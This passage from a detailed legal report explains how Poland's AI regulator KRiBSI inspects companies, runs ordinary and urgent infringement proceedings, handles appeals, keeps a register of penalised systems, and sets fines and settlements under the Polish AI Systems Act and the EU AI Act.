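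Inspectors can also look at data that the company keeps in another firm's cloud, but only as far as the company itself has access. For example, a shop that uses a foreign supplier's AI software over the internet can usually show its settings, its contract and the results it receives, but it has no access to the model itself. KRiBSI would have to approach the supplier to examine the model.

The Act protects some communication with lawyers. If the company declares that a document is covered, the inspector must leave it where it is, but may examine it enough to identify its author, addressee, title, subject and date. If the inspector doubts the declaration, the Competition Court receives the document in secure form. The court has one month to decide, and the company must prove that the protection applies. The court's order can be appealed to a higher court and takes effect only once it is final.

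Article 54 protects only communication created to obtain legal protection for the company during the inspection, and documents prepared solely for that purpose. It does not seem to cover an e-mail in which a lawyer warned the company a year before the inspection that its software was probably illegal. Such an e-mail could give KRiBSI good evidence that the company knew about the problem.

### The report and the recommendations

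After the inspection, the inspector writes a report and delivers it electronically. The company has 14 days to sign it or object in writing. TVN24's *Rząd szykuje kontrolę nad AI w Polsce. Komisja przyjęła projekt ustawy* reports that the Sejm's digital committee doubled this period from seven days and added a requirement that inspectors keep trade secrets and other information confidential.

The inspector considers the objections, investigates further if necessary and corrects the report where the company is right. If the inspector rejects an objection, the company must receive reasons. This is a reasonable way to correct factual mistakes, but the inspector who wrote the report also judges the objections to it. A company that neither signs nor objects counts as having refused to sign, which does not stop the procedure.

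If the report shows a breach, KRiBSI issues recommendations that call on the company to fix the problem and may suggest how. The company normally gets at least 30 days to do this and report back. KRiBSI can set a shorter deadline only if the company agrees or has committed the same kind of breach before.

A company that uses all its time has at least 51 days between notice of an inspection and the deadline for fixing the problem: seven before the inspection, 14 to file objections and 30 to carry out the recommendations. The inspection takes additional time, as does writing the report and the recommendations, and the Act sets no deadline for issuing either.

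Thirty days is a reasonable time to improve a badly worded notice on a chatbot, but much too long for a company that illegally scans its employees' faces for signs of anger. KRiBSI probably does not have to wait in the second case. Article 57 allows it to open infringement proceedings if the company ignores the recommendations, but Article 58 also requires it to open them when information from an inspection suggests a breach, and does not mention the 30 days.

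### The first inspection topics

Before KRiBSI began work, Krzypkowska named three topics, each based on a different rule in the EU AI Act. According to Rzeczpospolita, she told the Senate that the bans on "undressing" apps and child sexual abuse material were crucial for protecting women and children online.

| Topic | EU rule | Applies since | What an inspector mainly has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
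| Emotion recognition at work | Ban in Article 5(1)(f) | 2 February 2025 | Whether the system infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, without a medical or safety reason |
| "Undressing" apps | Ban that the Digital Omnibus on AI added to Article 5 | 2 December 2026 | Whether the provider meant the app to make such images, or failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse |
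| Deepfake labelling | Disclosure duty in Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Whether the material could pass as real, and whether the deployer disclosed that it was artificial |

The ban on emotion recognition covers some ordinary workplace software. Forsal's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?* lists examples from the European Commission's guidance, such as software that analyses the voices of call-centre staff, judges the emotional tone of video meetings or uses cameras to track how satisfied shop assistants look. An employer cannot avoid the ban by saying that the system is meant for training or for improving the atmosphere at work.

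The safety exception is narrow. A system that detects a driver's drowsiness to prevent a crash is legal under this rule, but one that gives a salesperson a low score for enthusiasm is not. The exception also does not cover reading employees' faces to prevent burnout. The guidance allows one kind of personal training, provided that the results do not reach the personnel department or affect the employee's job. An inspector would need to check where the results go, because a product brochure is unlikely to include that information.

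Companies may also add deepfake labels where none are needed. In her September interview, Krzypkowska gave the examples of a cat playing the ukulele and a little figure jumping out of a cereal box. She said companies add unnecessary labels because they are afraid, and that KRiBSI should explain when the law requires one. This makes sense, since people will pay less attention to labels if they see them on every cartoon.

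### First complaints

In the same September interview, a month before the rules on complaints took effect, Krzypkowska said that the first complaints had already arrived and that many concerned the labelling of content. She did not say how many there were. On 2 November, KRiBSI's home page had a link to a complaints page but no figures.

There is no sign that an inspection had begun by early December. In late November, Rzeczpospolita's *Przed kontrolą KRiBSI. Jak uporządkować używanie AI w firmie* was still advising companies to review their use of AI before a notice arrived. A slow start would be unsurprising because, according to Wprost, one team is to handle both complaints and inspections, and in October the ministry was still recruiting people with technical backgrounds for it.

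KRiBSI's first annual report must include the overall results of its inspections and assess how well the inspected organisations understood their duties. The Act does not expressly require the report to include the number of complaints, but KRiBSI must keep a register of them, so it could easily publish that number and how many complaints led to an inspection.

### Can an inspector judge a model?

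The Polish Act's chapter on inspections does not mention source code or weights (the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to produce its results). It probably still covers both when a company stores them on its own computers, because Article 52 extends to data and computer systems connected with the inspection.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act is more specific, but only for high-risk systems. Providers must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for its work. This can include remote access through a technical interface.

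The authority can see the source code only after making a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A provider could therefore refuse a request made before those tests and checks.

Article 74 doesn't mention weights either, but Annex VII of the regulation expressly lets a notified body see a trained model and its relevant parameters as a last resort. A provider could therefore argue that KRiBSI has no right to the weights. KRiBSI could answer that Article 74 doesn't limit its general powers and that Polish law gives it access to all kinds of data.

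If a high-risk system is built on another company's general-purpose AI model, KRiBSI may be unable to finish investigating it because it cannot obtain information about the model. Article 75 of the EU AI Act then lets KRiBSI ask the European Commission's AI Office to get that information.

None of this seriously hinders the first inspections. To find out whether a call centre scores its employees' moods, an inspector can read the contract, the settings and the managers' reports. Anyone who sees a deepfake can check whether it is labelled. For an "undressing" app, the inspector can look at the advertising, the filters and the record of users' requests. Testing the app is riskier, because an inspector checking whether it produces images of child abuse might create illegal material.

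The high-risk requirements will be harder to check. A recruitment system may have excellent documentation and still reject good candidates for bad reasons. Even experts often cannot tell from a model's weights how it will treat a particular person, so it is usually more useful to run the system on many test cases and compare the results. Article 52 gives inspectors access to the data in a company's systems but does not clearly let them run such tests, so a company might dispute their right to do so.

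Article 52 gives inspectors a simpler method by expressly letting them make their own calculations from a company's databases. If an employer has kept its records, an inspector can compare the system's rejection rates for women and men with similar qualifications without examining the model. The employer and the provider would have to explain a large difference, although it would not prove a breach.

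## Infringement proceedings, orders and appeals

An inspection can end only in recommendations, so KRiBSI has to open infringement proceedings to issue a binding order. Under the AI Systems Act, ordinary proceedings can take up to six months, and urgent proceedings, for systems that endanger people, can take up to seven days.

### How a case opens

Under Article 58 of the Dziennik Ustaw text, KRiBSI opens proceedings on its own initiative, for example after an inspection or a complaint. Any KRiBSI member, the Social Council and the listed public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request proceedings.

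The Act leaves it unclear whether KRiBSI can refuse such a request. Article 58 reads like a duty to open the case, so a single nominee could apparently force the other members to open one. But KRiBSI needs an order to open proceedings, and its members vote on every order. If the majority votes no, whoever made the request has no remedy under the Act. KRiBSI will probably treat a request as a proposal to vote on.

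Time spent negotiating a settlement does not count towards the six-month limit. The Act does not specify what happens if KRiBSI takes longer. Under general administrative law, an authority that misses a deadline normally keeps its power to decide, and the party can complain about the delay. But the deadline in Article 60 is worded more strictly than most, so a company that receives a late decision may well ask the Competition Court to overturn it.

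### Warnings

If KRiBSI reasonably suspects that a party is breaking the rules, it may issue a warning or go straight to a decision. A warning sets out the steps the party could take to comply with the law. Article 61 gives three examples: blocking users' access to all or part of the system, correcting how the system works, and informing the people who use it or are affected by it. KRiBSI may also suggest other steps.

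The party has 21 days from receiving the warning to report on how it has carried out these steps. If it has not carried them out, KRiBSI may:

- order it to inform users, business partners, employees or other people whom the system affects
- notify the Polish bodies that protect fundamental rights, the European Commission, the European AI Board, the EU's scientific panel on AI and the authorities of other member states
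- announce in its section of the Public Information Bulletin that the party did not comply

Only the order to inform people places a new duty on the party. If a company is warned to switch off a feature and refuses, KRiBSI cannot use Article 61 to force it to comply.

Publicity may still be effective, because a bank would not want its customers to read that it had ignored the AI regulator. But at this stage KRiBSI only suspects an infringement, and the announcement could harm a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong.

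The party can go to the Competition Court to challenge both the warning and the order to inform people. The Act provides no separate appeal against the announcement or the notices to other authorities, so a company that wants to prevent them has to challenge the warning within a week of receiving it.

### The decision and the 14 days

If KRiBSI finds an infringement and the parties have not reached a settlement, it must issue a decision. Under Article 62, the decision orders the party to remove the effects of the infringement within 14 days of receiving it. KRiBSI takes timely compliance into account when it decides on a fine, which suggests that the fine normally comes in a later decision.

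Removing the effects of an infringement is not quite the same as ending it. An employer that illegally scored its staff's emotions could delete the scores but leave the software running. KRiBSI would argue that it can order the employer to stop, because the effects continue as long as the software runs. Article 82, in the chapter on settlements, supports this reading because it mentions decisions that order a system's withdrawal from the market and bans that KRiBSI can impose alongside a fine.

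Fourteen days is enough to add a missing notice to a chatbot, but very little time to retrain a model or replace software that a company uses in all its branches. A company that has to do either may need to switch the system off to meet the deadline, even if KRiBSI only wanted it to make changes.

### The urgent track

Article 63 requires KRiBSI to open urgent proceedings when it has sufficient reason to find that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system directly endangers people's life, health, safety or fundamental rights, KRiBSI may order its operator to stop using it or to withdraw it from the market or from use. KRiBSI may make the order enforceable at once. The proceedings must end within seven days of opening.

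KRiBSI can issue this order without finding an infringement. It could therefore stop a hospital from using a system that met every formal requirement but kept missing heart attacks. It must tell the European Commission, the notified body that assessed the system (if there was one), and the authorities of any other member states the case concerns.

Anyone who ignores the order commits an offence punishable by a fine or by restriction of liberty, which in Poland usually means unpaid community work. Managers who ignore it on a company's behalf face the same penalties. The Act creates no such offence for ignoring an ordinary infringement decision.

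When KRiBSI can use the urgent track will depend largely on what it and the courts count as a direct risk to fundamental rights. Software that reads employees' emotions arguably endangers the rights of everyone it scans, so KRiBSI could use the urgent track for many practices the EU AI Act bans. It would struggle to justify an urgent order against a shop whose chatbot failed to tell customers it was a machine.

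The seven-day limit also applies when the risk turns out not to be direct, but Article 63 does not provide for an order in those cases. For example, a scheduling system might slowly push older employees into worse shifts. If KRiBSI concludes that the risk is real but indirect, it has to continue under the ordinary procedure or use its powers under EU law.

### Can KRiBSI assess a system in a week?

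KRiBSI would have little time to examine a system before the vote if it started from nothing on the day the case opened. Even in urgent cases, it must ask for outside technical help at least three days before an inspection. If it opened a case on a Tuesday and asked for help that day, the inspection could begin on Friday. The inspectors would then have the weekend and Monday to examine the system, and the members would have to vote by the following Tuesday.

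EU market surveillance rules normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, which is longer than the whole urgent procedure. An authority may act sooner if the danger is urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

KRiBSI can avoid most of this difficulty by collecting its evidence before it opens the urgent case. This fits Article 63, which requires KRiBSI to have sufficient reason to open one. It could use an inspection to obtain the documents and run any tests, then spend the seven days on the company's response and the vote. But if it prepared for two months, the company would ask why KRiBSI had waited to act on such a direct danger.

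The amount of technical work also depends on the system. Checking whether an employer scores its staff's moods takes little work, while measuring how often a medical system misses a disease may take weeks of tests. But KRiBSI would not need an exact error rate to show a direct risk. A few well-documented cases in which seriously ill patients were sent home because of the system's errors might be enough.

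If the seven days pass without a decision, KRiBSI can still open ordinary proceedings. The Act also does not forbid a second urgent case about the same system. A second case would be reasonable if new evidence appeared, but a court would probably object if KRiBSI opened one urgent case after another just to gain time.

### The power that parliament removed

The government bill on the Sejm's website would have let KRiBSI respond much more strongly to an ignored warning, by ordering the party to block users' access to the system or to withdraw all or part of it from the market or from use. The text that went to the Senate, the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), and the final Act both omit this power. Parliament also gave parties 21 days instead of 14 to report back on a warning.

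There were good reasons to distrust this power. KRiBSI needs only a reasonable suspicion to issue a warning, so it could have taken a product off the market before establishing that it broke any rule. A start-up with one product might have gone bankrupt before winning its appeal. But parliament could have kept a milder version, such as a short block that needed the Competition Court's approval. As the law stands, KRiBSI can use a warning to suggest blocking a system, but it cannot enforce that suggestion under Article 61.

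EU law fills much of the gap, though on stricter conditions. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority that has reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from the national market.

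The EU's general market surveillance regulation (2019/1020) also covers infringements that endanger no one. It requires authorities to restrict or withdraw a product if the company responsible fails to correct a breach. The EU AI Act extends these rules to deployers.

KRiBSI could claim these powers, like the power to make unannounced visits, under Article 6 of the Polish Act. A company facing a ban could reply that parliament deliberately removed the power to impose one. This argument is weak where Article 79 applies, because that article addresses the authority directly and a national parliament cannot cancel it. The argument is somewhat stronger for the general regulation, which leaves member states to give their authorities the powers.

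KRiBSI can therefore very probably ban a dangerous system once it has established a breach. It has lost the power to block a system on suspicion when nobody is in direct danger.

The procedure for using the EU powers is less clear. PIIT's *Stanowisko ustawa o systemach AI* (2024) criticised the first draft for making it hard to work out how the Polish rules related to the EU AI Act and the general regulation. The final Act does little to resolve this. Its list of decisions open to appeal omits measures based on EU law alone. KRiBSI would therefore be wise to put any ban into a decision under Article 62 or 63, so that the company knows where to appeal.

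### Appeals to the Competition Court

A company sends its appeal to KRiBSI, which forwards it to the Competition Court with the case file. The company must state what is wrong with the decision, give brief reasons and evidence, and specify the value of the dispute. The court rejects late appeals.

| What the company challenges | Time limit | Court fee | Does the appeal suspend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
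| Warning | One week | 500 złoty | Probably not, unless KRiBSI agrees |
| Order to inform users and others | One week | 500 złoty | Probably not, unless KRiBSI agrees |
| Infringement decision | One month | 1,000 złoty | Disputable |
| Urgent order | One month | 1,000 złoty | Not if KRiBSI made it enforceable at once |
| Fine | One month | 1,000 złoty | Yes |

The fees are low and should not deter even a small firm. The one-week limit is a bigger obstacle, because a company without an in-house lawyer may spend much of that week finding one. Konfederacja's amendment would have extended the limit to a month, but the Sejm rejected it in June.

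If KRiBSI accepts all or part of an appeal, it can revoke or change its decision within 14 days of receiving the appeal, without sending the file to the court. It must also state whether the original decision lacked a legal basis or grossly violated the law. The company can appeal against the new decision, and may have to do so if it wants a court to consider the arguments KRiBSI rejected.

The court can uphold or overturn a decision, or change it in whole or in part and rule on the substance of the case. For example, if KRiBSI ordered a company to withdraw a whole program, the court could let the company keep the program without the illegal feature. If the company wins, the court must also state whether KRiBSI acted without a legal basis or grossly violated the law. A finding that it did would help the company claim compensation from the state.

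Either side can appeal against the judgment to a higher court. A further appeal on points of law can go to the Supreme Court, whatever the value of the dispute.

### When an appeal suspends a decision

A company must pay a fine within 30 days of the decision becoming final, so it does not have to pay while its appeal is pending.

Whether an appeal suspends the rest of an infringement decision is less clear. Under Article 67, an appeal suspends enforcement of the fine, which suggests that other orders stay in force. But the general Code of Administrative Procedure, which fills gaps in the Act, normally suspends a decision under appeal. Article 108 also lets KRiBSI make a decision enforceable at once, a power it would hardly need if appeals never suspended its orders.

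The second reading seems slightly better, but KRiBSI can avoid the dispute by using Article 108. It must then consider the harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights that the system has caused or is very likely to cause. The new court rules do not expressly allow the Competition Court to pause such a decision, although comparable rules for UOKiK's decisions do. A company might still persuade the court to pause the decision under general rules of civil procedure.

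The 14 days for removing the effects of an infringement end before the month for filing an appeal, so a company that appeals on the last day may already have missed its deadline to comply. A company that wants to rely on the second reading should therefore appeal within the first 14 days.

### The register of penalised systems

Article 66 requires KRiBSI to publish its decisions, without trade secrets and other confidential information, and to indicate whether they are final. It must also publish a register of the AI systems for which it has issued a fine. Each entry contains:

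- the names of the system and of the operator that the decision concerns
- a description of how the system works and the rules at issue
- EU AI Act decisions by the European Commission or other member states about the same operator or a company linked to it
- decisions by other Polish market surveillance authorities about the same system under other laws
- the case reference and a link to the decision

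The register should be useful to an employer choosing recruitment software, who could see whether a supplier's systems have led to fines in Germany as well as in Poland. But it covers only systems that have led to a fine. If KRiBSI orders a company to withdraw a dangerous system but imposes no fine, the register will not include the system. KRiBSI must still publish the decision, so a careful buyer would have to check its published decisions as well as the register.

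An entry could also be unfair to a provider. If an employer misuses an ordinary program and KRiBSI fines the employer, the register will also name the program. The description should make clear who broke the rules, but many readers may look only at the program's name.

A system can enter the register before a court has considered the fine, because Article 66 requires only that KRiBSI has issued the fine. The article contains no rule on when to delete an entry. If the Competition Court overturns the fine, the company would have a strong argument for removal, but a system whose provider has fixed the fault might stay in the register indefinitely.

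### An example: software that listens for irritation

Suppose a call centre in Łódź uses software that analyses its employees' voices for signs of irritation and sends each employee's score to a manager. In January 2027, inspectors obtain the contract, the settings and several managers' reports. The software appears to break the ban on emotion recognition at work, and KRiBSI opens a case on Tuesday 2 February.

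The table shows how the case might develop on each track if the company receives every document on the day KRiBSI issues it. KRiBSI chooses when to issue its warning, orders and decisions. The other dates follow from the Act.

| Day | Date in 2027 | Ordinary track | Urgent track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 February | KRiBSI opens proceedings | KRiBSI opens proceedings |
| 6 | 8 February | – | KRiBSI orders the company to stop using the software at once |
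| 7 | 9 February | – | Time limit for the proceedings ends |
| 14 | 16 February | KRiBSI warns the company to switch off the voice analysis and tell its employees | – |
| 21 | 23 February | Last day to challenge the warning | – |
| 34 | 8 March | – | Last day to appeal; the company appeals |
| 35 | 9 March | Last day to report on the warning; the company does not reply | – |
| 42 | 16 March | KRiBSI orders the company to inform its employees and announces that it ignored the warning | – |
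| 48 | 22 March | – | Last day for KRiBSI to correct its order |
| 49 | 23 March | Last day to challenge the order to inform employees | – |
| 120 | 2 June | KRiBSI issues an infringement decision | – |
| 134 | 16 June | Last day to remove the effects of the infringement | – |
| 150 | 2 July | Last day to appeal; the company appeals | – |
| 164 | 16 July | Last day for KRiBSI to correct its decision | – |
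| 181 | 2 August | Time limit for the proceedings ends | – |

On the urgent track, the company has to switch the software off on day 6, while on the ordinary track it does not have to until day 134. If it appealed in early June, it could argue that it need not act until the court had ruled, unless KRiBSI had made the decision immediately enforceable.

KRiBSI could make the ordinary track much faster. It already has most of its evidence from the inspection, so it could skip the warning and issue its decision in early March. The company would then have to comply by the second half of March.

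A mistake by KRiBSI harms the company more under the urgent track. If an expert showed the Competition Court that the software measured only how loudly employees spoke and did not infer their emotions, the ban would not apply, but the company would have been without its software since 8 February. It could seek compensation from the state, and a finding that KRiBSI had grossly violated the law would make its claim easier.

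## Fines and settlements

KRiBSI can fine a company as well as order it to undo a breach. The EU AI Act sets the maximum fines, but the rules for reducing them, published in Dziennik Ustaw, come mostly from Polish law. They let KRiBSI cut a fine by up to 90% if a company reports itself, or waive it in exceptional cases.

### The ceilings

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three maximum fines, depending on the infringement. Each maximum is either a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets.

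The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, applied the lower maximum fine only to SMEs. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this to small mid-caps, which are too big to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees. The extension, in the new Article 99(6a) of the official text on EUR-Lex, does not cover fines for prohibited practices.

| Infringement | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | SMEs | Small mid-caps | Larger companies |
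|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% | Lower figure | Higher figure | Higher figure |
| Transparency duties and listed duties of providers, deployers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and notified bodies | €15 million | 3% | Lower figure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million | 1% | Lower figure | Lower figure | Higher figure |

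The exception for prohibited practices means that a growing company can face a much higher maximum fine. An SME with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €2.8 million for an illegal emotion-recognition system. If it hires enough people to become a small mid-cap, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover stays the same. The omnibus was meant to make such growth easier, but EU legislators evidently didn't want to extend the lower cap to the worst infringements.

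The omnibus also added two duties to the middle row, both about cooperation between companies in the supply chain of a high-risk system. One requires a component supplier to agree in writing what technical information it will give the provider.

### Breaches that carry no fine

The middle row covers only the duties listed in Article 99. It leaves out the duty to support employees' knowledge of AI and the duty of some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it.

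Article 104 of the Polish Act allows fines only in the cases set out in the EU AI Act's chapter on penalties, so KRiBSI probably cannot fine a company for breaching a duty that the chapter omits. It can still order the company to correct the breach. The government wrote in its explanatory statement, on the Sejm's website, that the bill allowed fines for every kind of breach of the EU Act, but the wording of the Polish Act doesn't support this. The EU Act requires member states to provide penalties for any infringement, and Poland may have failed to meet this requirement.

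The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. Under Article 75c of the European Parliament and Council's omnibus text, it can impose fines up to the middle ceiling for breaches of duties that Article 99 doesn't list and for ignoring its decisions. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The Polish Act doesn't let KRiBSI impose daily penalties. If a company ignored an ordinary order, KRiBSI would have to rely on the general law on administrative enforcement, which allows much smaller coercive fines.

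### How KRiBSI sets the amount

KRiBSI must weigh the factors in Article 99(7) of the EU AI Act and refer to them in its reasons. In brief, they are:

- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage it did
- whether the company acted deliberately or carelessly, and what precautions it had taken
- what it gained, or what losses it avoided
- whether it reported the breach, cooperated and tried to limit the harm
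- its size, turnover and market share
- fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct

Neither law sets a starting amount or a scale for fines, so KRiBSI has wide discretion below the ceiling. Companies will probably learn more from its first few fines than from the list.

KRiBSI can ask a company for the figures it needs to work out the maximum fine, and the company has 14 days to supply them. If it doesn't, or if the figures are unusable, KRiBSI estimates them from the company's size, type of business and public financial data, and the estimate may be higher than the actual figures.

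KRiBSI converts the fixed sums into złoty at the National Bank of Poland's average euro rate for 28 January, or the next available rate if the bank publishes none that day. Poland's data protection law uses the same date. The Act doesn't specify whether the rate comes from the year of the breach or the year of the decision, but the difference will usually be small.

It is less clear whether KRiBSI can fine an employer for conduct from before its power to impose fines began. The ban on emotion recognition at work is much older than that power. Under the general Code of Administrative Procedure, the earlier law applies if it was milder. An employer that switched off its emotion recognition software in September 2026, before the power began, would therefore have a good argument that it cannot be fined. An employer that kept using the software into November would not, though it could argue that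 only the weeks after the power began should count.

### Payment, and the missing waiver

A company with an important reason can ask KRiBSI to postpone payment or accept instalments. KRiBSI then charges interest at the reduced rate used for late taxes, from the day after the request. The company can challenge a refusal in the Competition Court.

Under the general code, most Polish authorities can caution an offender instead of fining it if the breach was minor and has ended, or if another authority has already punished the same conduct sufficiently. Article 110 removes this option in KRiBSI's cases. For example, if UODO has already fined an employer for recording its staff's voices, KRiBSI must take that fine into account but cannot use it as grounds for a caution.

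This looks harsh for small breaches. For example, a bakery that forgets to label a deepfake in an advertisement and adds the label the same day cannot rely on the usual rule. KRiBSI could still impose a token fine, because the EU AI Act sets no minimum, or agree to a settlement without a fine, although a settlement involves a lot of paperwork for a small business.

### Can KRiBSI fine public bodies?

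KRiBSI can almost certainly fine public bodies. The EU AI Act leaves each member state to decide how far its authorities can fine them. The Polish Act allows fines on anyone who must comply with the EU regulation and makes no exception for public bodies within KRiBSI's remit. The government confirmed in its explanatory statement that the rules cover both the public and private sectors.

Under data protection law, the regulator UODO can fine most public bodies no more than 100,000 złoty. The AI Systems Act has no such cap, so a city that used a banned system could in theory be fined up to €35 million. The new commission, KRiBSI, would be unlikely to impose a fine close to that amount, since it would lead to worse services for residents.

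A fine on a ministry would achieve even less, because the money would come from the state budget and return to it. An order to stop using the system would matter more, and so would the publicity.

### Who can settle

A settlement (*układ*) is an agreement in which a company ends and discloses an infringement in return for a lighter sanction. The ministry's February 2025 draft already included settlements, according to a text published by the business association ZPP (2025).

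KRiBSI can agree to a settlement if settling would serve the aims of the EU AI Act and the Polish Act better than an ordinary decision. The company must have stopped or corrected the infringement. It must also disclose all the important facts, provide evidence and name anyone who took part. A call centre that scored its employees' moods would therefore have to name the supplier that helped it, and KRiBSI could open a separate case against that supplier.

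Article 70 rules out a settlement if the company's conduct led to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

These harms come from the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but the Polish Act leaves out one part of that definition, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Settlements would probably have been of little use otherwise, because the banned practices are among the few things KRiBSI can punish today, and nearly all of them, including emotion recognition at work and social scoring, affect fundamental rights.

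According to the omnibus's recitals, intimate deepfakes can cause serious and lasting psychological harm. If an "undressing" app had seriously damaged a victim's mental health, KRiBSI would still have good grounds to refuse its provider a settlement.

### How a settlement works

Either side can start the process once proceedings are open.

1. KRiBSI issues an order stating that a settlement is possible. It allows up to a month to reach one, and can add up to three months in justified cases.
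2. The company has 14 days to declare that it wants to settle. It can change its mind until it accepts the final terms.
3. The company hands over its facts and evidence and declares that it has disclosed everything it knows. Lying in this declaration is a crime.
4. KRiBSI drafts the settlement, states the proposed reduction and gives the company at least 14 days to accept. The deadline from step 1 stops running in the meantime.
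5. The company accepts by making a declaration whose wording the Act prescribes. A declaration with different wording has no effect, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. KRiBSI puts the terms into a final decision.

A company that accepts a settlement gives up its right to appeal to the Competition Court. It can also promise to repair the effects of the infringement or compensate people for damage, including damage that appears later. These promises are optional, but they help determine how much the fine is reduced. The people harmed have no formal role in the talks, so KRiBSI could settle with an employer without asking the employees what compensation they wanted.

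Since 2023, the financial regulator, KNF, has used a settlement with the same name as KRiBSI's. Durma and Wajda (2024) asked whether KNF's version was closer to UOKiK's leniency programme for companies that confess or to a contract between an authority and a company, which general Polish administrative procedure does not provide for. KRiBSI's version looks much more like leniency, because KRiBSI writes the terms and the company can only accept or reject them as a whole.

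If the talks fail, neither KRiBSI nor other authorities can use the company's new statements as evidence against it. This protection covers information "having the character of a statement by the party", which may not include old e-mails or contracts. KRiBSI could also look for independent evidence of what it has learned, and the rule doesn't clearly stop an employee from using the information in a private lawsuit.

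If the company breaks an important promise, KRiBSI reopens the case. It can do so for ten years after the company receives the decision. It may then impose a full fine, minus what the company has already paid, and add a ban or order the system's withdrawal.

The AI Office has a simpler alternative. A company it supervises can offer commitments that would bring it into line with the law, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The company doesn't have to confess or name its partners. Companies with similar problems could therefore get quite different terms, depending on whether the Polish commission or the AI Office supervises them.

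### The reductions

An ordinary settlement reduces the fine by 20% to 70%. The reduction is 30% to 90% for a company that reported itself, if it had already stopped the infringement and KRiBSI opened the case because of its report. KRiBSI can also drop a ban or another order and impose only a fine. In exceptional circumstances, for example if the company has repaired all the damage, KRiBSI can waive the sanctions completely.

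KRiBSI calculates the reduction from the fine it would have imposed without a settlement. A company that settles gives up its right to appeal, so no court can check that figure. An authority that wanted to look generous could start from 15 million złoty instead of 10 million and offer a larger discount. The company's best protection is to ask for a detailed calculation before it accepts.

Article 107 provides for a separate reduction of 10% to 50% in a fine, without a settlement. A company qualifies if it carries out the steps in an earlier warning within three months of receiving the fine, as long as nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Serious damage to property rules out a settlement but not this reduction.

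The government described this as a reward for cooperating and reacting quickly. That is slightly odd, because a company that obeyed the warning at once would probably not qualify. Any reward for that company would have to come when KRiBSI first set the fine. A company that never received a warning cannot qualify either.

Payment can also be due before the deadline for carrying out the warning. If a company receives its fine on 1 March and doesn't appeal, the fine becomes final in early April and payment is due in early May, but the company has until 1 June to carry out the warning. It may have to pay in full and then ask for part of the money back, and Article 107 doesn't mention refunds.

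The Article 107 reduction may also conflict with EU state aid law, because the Act allows for the possibility that it counts as aid. Small "de minimis" aid is normally limited to €300,000 per company over three years, so KRiBSI may need to show that a large reduction is not aid or is allowed on other grounds.

### An example in złoty

If the central bank's rate for 28 January is 4.20 złoty to the euro, the three fixed sums are 147 million, 63 million and 31.5 million złoty. The table compares the ceilings for three companies with different turnovers.

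| Infringement | SME, turnover 40 million złoty | Small mid-cap, turnover 400 million | Large company, turnover 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 2.8 million | 147 million | 175 million |
| Transparency or another listed duty | 1.2 million | 12 million | 75 million |
| Misleading answers | 0.4 million | 4 million | 31.5 million |

The small mid-cap could be fined more than a third of its annual turnover for a prohibited practice, a far larger share than either of the others faces. KRiBSI could hardly justify a fine that large, because penalties must be proportionate and take into account whether such companies can survive them.

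If the large company scored its employees' emotions and KRiBSI considered a fine of 10 million złoty appropriate, that fine would be less than 6% of the ceiling.

| What happens | Reduction | Fine in złoty |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | – | 10 million |
| The company carries out an earlier warning within three months of the fine | 10–50% | 5–9 million |
| The company settles after KRiBSI finds the breach | 20–70% | 3–8 million |
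| The company reports itself and settles | 30–90% | 1–7 million |
| The company settles in exceptional circumstances | Full waiver | 0 |

The ranges overlap so much that a company that reports itself could pay 7 million złoty while another that KRiBSI caught pays 3 million. The Act allows this even if their conduct was similar, though the difference would then be hard to defend.

### Penalties for individuals

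Under Article 112, anyone who obstructs an inspection, infringement proceedings or settlement talks faces a fine or restriction of liberty, the same penalties that Article 113 sets for defying an urgent order. This includes people who act for a company, such as a manager who locks inspectors out of the server room.

Under Article 114, courts treat these cases as petty offences, for which Polish law normally limits fines to 5,000 złoty and restriction of liberty to one month. The government called the penalties comparable with those in other areas, including data protection, but obstructing an inspection by UODO, the data protection office, is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

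The weakness matters most for urgent orders. If a hospital defied an order against a system that was dangerous but broke no rule, there might be no basis for a large fine on the hospital, and its director would risk only a small one.

Misleading answers fall under the EU ceilings on fines instead, so that nobody is punished twice for them. Anyone who signs a false declaration in settlement talks can be sentenced to up to eight years in prison under the Criminal Code.

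Article 111 applies part of the tax code to unpaid fines. That part can make directors personally liable for a company's debts if the company cannot pay and the directors failed to file for bankruptcy in time.

### Do settlements expose breaches or weaken deterrence?

The government argued that settlements would encourage companies to cooperate, help KRiBSI establish the facts quickly and get victims compensated sooner. The argument is strong when the regulator is small, because much illegal use of AI happens inside companies, where the people affected may not know about it and so can't complain. For example, employees may not know that their software is scoring their voices.

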